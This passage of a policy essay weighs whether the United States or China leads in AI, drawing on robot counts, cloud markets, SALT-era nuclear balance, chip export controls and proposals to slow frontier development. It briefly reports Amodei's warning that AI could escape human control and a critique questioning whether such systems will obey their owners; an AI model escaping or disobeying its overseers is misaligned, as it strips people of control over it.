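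The gap in factory robots is much clearer. In 2024 China had 2,027,200 in operation and the United States 393,700. That is about five times as many robots for a little over four times the population. The United States is far ahead in cloud computing, which most businesses need to run AI widely. CSIS doubts that China has an overall advantage in diffusion, and adds that some of the AI models used in the United States are Chinese. Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

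Agreeing that growth is the goal therefore isn't enough to rank the two countries. Analysts would still have to choose between measuring robots and measuring cloud services, or between counting companies that have tried AI and counting workers who use it.

### Whether the two countries want the same thing

Brookings argues that the United States and China are making different bets on AI. America's four largest cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, in the hope of building human-level systems. Chinese companies compete more on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots, cars and smart glasses, and China's industrial policy encourages this. CSIS describes a similar split and says the Chinese approach rests on the theory that models tailored to an industry will pay off sooner than frontier models.

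If that account is complete, each country may be ahead in its own race. The table shows which country the evidence favours for each goal.

| Goal | What counts most | Country ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Automate AI research | best models, computing power | United States |
| Raise productivity across the economy | use by firms, engineering skills | unclear |
| Automate factories and build robots | robots, manufacturing | China |
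| Supply other countries with AI | price, openness, cloud services | China on open models, United States on cloud services |

On the last row, Brookings reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world's cloud infrastructure market.

Judging each country by its own goal is a version of the benefit-of-the-doubt method, which lets both the United States and China come first. China also may not have chosen its goal freely. Brookings attributes its focus on efficiency partly to a shortage of chips, so Chinese companies might pursue AGI as eagerly as American ones if they could buy all the chips they wanted. DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive already talk about AGI. And Washington's aims go beyond building the most capable model, since the Trump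 administration also promotes exports of American AI technology.

A defender of the single finish line can reply that a race can harm a country that never entered it. If the first system to automate AI research gave its owner a decisive military advantage, China would suffer if another country built that system first, whatever China's own aims were. This is a good reply, but it makes the whole argument depend on how large and lasting the advantage would be.

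### How long an advantage would last

Anthropic argues that a lead is self-reinforcing. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms and stronger models, and those models help build their successors. It also warns that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had such a system.

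Faster progress alone does not make a lead last longer, because a follower can stay six months behind however fast both countries move. The lag grows if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did, for example because it has fewer chips. Suppose the leader doubles its score in 12 months, while the follower reaches the same starting score six months later and takes 24 months to double it. The follower then reaches the doubled score 18 months after the leader. A durable lead would therefore come from the difference in computing power, or from whatever the leader did to obstruct its rival while it was ahead.

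Being first may not give a country a lasting advantage. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945 but lost its monopoly when the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a 2025 essay, suggests that the advantage of being first in AI may also fade as frontier models become easier to obtain.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that a higher benchmark score doesn't become military power on its own. Drones also need minerals, factories, trained units and supply lines. A lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, as it would if China could break into American weapons systems undetected. Anthropic anticipates this objection, arguing that governments can field a new capability within weeks. That is plausible for hacking, which needs little besides software, but much less plausible for drones.

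Bauschard also points to a tension in Amodei's argument. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that the same systems will obey the governments that own them. That assumption looks less safe as AI becomes more decisive.

### The nuclear balance of the 1970s

American and Soviet officials faced a similar ranking problem over nuclear weapons. In May 1972 the two countries signed the agreements known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. One of them, the Interim Agreement, froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years.

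| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, maximum allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers, which the agreement did not cover | about 450 | about 150 |
| Warheads on missiles and bombers, 1972 | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |

To reach its maximum on submarines, each side had to retire some older land-based missiles, which left ceilings of 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. Soviet missiles could also carry a much heavier payload. But American missiles were more accurate, and the United States had more than twice as many warheads because it had begun to put several on one missile, so neither side led on every measure.

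The purpose of the weapons determined how much each advantage counted. Against a city, analysts rated a warhead roughly by its explosive yield raised to the power 2/3. Against an underground missile silo, they divided that figure by the square of the typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore quadrupled the silo rating, as did making the warhead eight times as powerful. Two arsenals could compare quite differently depending on whether the targets were cities or silos.

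Senator Henry Jackson thought the agreement left the United States behind. At his urging, Congress asked the president not to accept lower limits than the Soviet Union's in any future treaty. Supporters replied that the United States led in bombers, warheads and accuracy. In July 1974 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, asked reporters in frustration, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?"

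That year the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, made "essential equivalence" the official aim. Harold Brown, who held the post later in the decade, explained this to mean that American advantages should offset Soviet ones, Soviet forces should not become a means of coercion, and nobody should see the United States as inferior. This is close to what Chang calls being on a par, since neither side was ahead and they were not equal in any measurable way.

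Negotiators still needed numbers. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Launchers suited a treaty because each side could count them by satellite. Warheads were harder to count, and accuracy was even harder to measure.

Critics of essential equivalence included Paul Nitze, a former SALT negotiator, who warned that the Soviet Union could turn its heavier payload into more warheads. It later put multiple warheads on its large missiles, and by the mid-1980s it had closed most of the gap with the United States in warheads. A country may similarly turn computing power into better AI models, so anyone who judges two countries equivalent today also needs to consider what each could do with its strengths later.

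Small differences between the arsenals mattered little because either country could have destroyed the other even after a surprise attack. The comparison with AI is limited because nobody has shown that AI has a similar point beyond which more capability adds nothing. Those who want a wide American lead believe there is no such point.

### The lead in the debate on chip exports

Advocates of restricting China's access to chips have cited both a large lead and a shrinking one. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" in frontier capabilities. By July it was urging tighter controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

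Opponents can use the same shrinking gap to argue that the controls have failed. CEPA judges that the controls may be slowing China but are clearly not stopping it. Both sides need to know how large the gap would have been without controls, which no leaderboard measures.

The two camps disagree more deeply about which dimension to choose. The Center for a New American Security, in an estimate Ostrovsky cites, found that rules the Trump administration issued in January could let Chinese companies buy 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than double what Chinese manufacturers expected to make in 2026. Janet Egan, an analyst at the center, objected that this equips America's main competitor with what it most lacks. People who object in this way treat computing power as the dimension that limits all the others.

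Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, notes that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed about China all year. Huang has long argued that developers everywhere, including in China, should build on American technology. On that view, a ranking should measure the market share of American chips and software, and a sale to China counts as a gain, whereas Amodei would count it as a loss.

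In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks in July, and listed three policy questions this raised: how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict open-weight Chinese models, and how to spread American AI abroad. A single figure for the lead does not help in choosing among them, since the first concerns capability and the other two concern use.

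### How much slowing the lead allows

In September Amodei proposed that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *We Must Pace the Frontier* says that a coordinated slowdown could give developers time without sacrificing the American lead.

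Treating a country's AI lead as time it can use requires an estimate of that lead in months. Published estimates for 2026 range from about one month to eleven, depending on the index and on whether the analyst looks backward or forward.

The right number also depends on how the follower reacts. Suppose the United States is 8 points ahead on the ECI, both countries gain 14 points a year, and American companies halve their pace. If China keeps its pace, it catches up after 8 / 7 years, or about 14 months. By then the Americans have lost just under seven months of progress, which is their whole lead, consistent with Amodei's limit.

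If half of China's gains derive from American models and shrink in proportion, China gains 10.5 points a year and needs about 27 months to catch up, and the Americans can give up almost 14 months of progress. *America First*, a newsletter essay, calls something like this very plausible. It adds that companies could slow the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal work nearly as much.

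*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, turns the idea into proposals for legislation. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to maintain its export controls, and he backs three bills on chips. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he answers worries about China by arguing that America has other ways to restrain it and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. His plan thus relies on an exchange rate between two dimensions, in which restricting China's computing power gives American companies more time on models.

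One proposal is a speed limit on using AI to build the next AI. Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Fourteen days is shorter than any estimate of the lead, but the delay recurs with each generation of models. With six generations a year, the delays would total 84 days a year if each one slowed progress by its full length. A one-month lead would be gone after the third generation, while an eight-month lead would last almost three years.

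The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, arguing that delaying American releases by even a month could put American leadership at risk. A month matters more to Meta than to Anthropic or OpenAI, because Meta's best model scored the same as DeepSeek's on the ECI in September.

| Position | What counts as the lead | What the argument needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Trump: keep going | America's overall position | only who is ahead |
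| Zuckerberg: no delays | release dates of models | that the gap is small |
| Amodei: slow down within limits | capability of models, with chips to protect it | the gap in months, and how chips affect it |
| Huang: sell more widely | share of the world using American technology | market shares |

Trump and Amodei agree that the United States is ahead but draw opposite conclusions. Trump's argument requires only that the United States be ahead, which is easier to establish than how far ahead it is. But knowing only which country is ahead is not enough to show that a given delay would be too long.

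Amodei's plan also asks for cooperation with China while trying to keep China behind, and Chinese officials noticed. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that America seeks "technological hegemony in AI". *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments ruled out halting AI, so the coordinated slowdown found little support abroad either.

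Anthropic maintains that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America's lead is large. The history of nuclear arms control suggests the opposite. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union, which was far behind, refused. It accepted limits in 1972, after catching up in launchers. A wide lead may also look threatening. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

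Smaller agreements may not need parity. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, with American models still ahead, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
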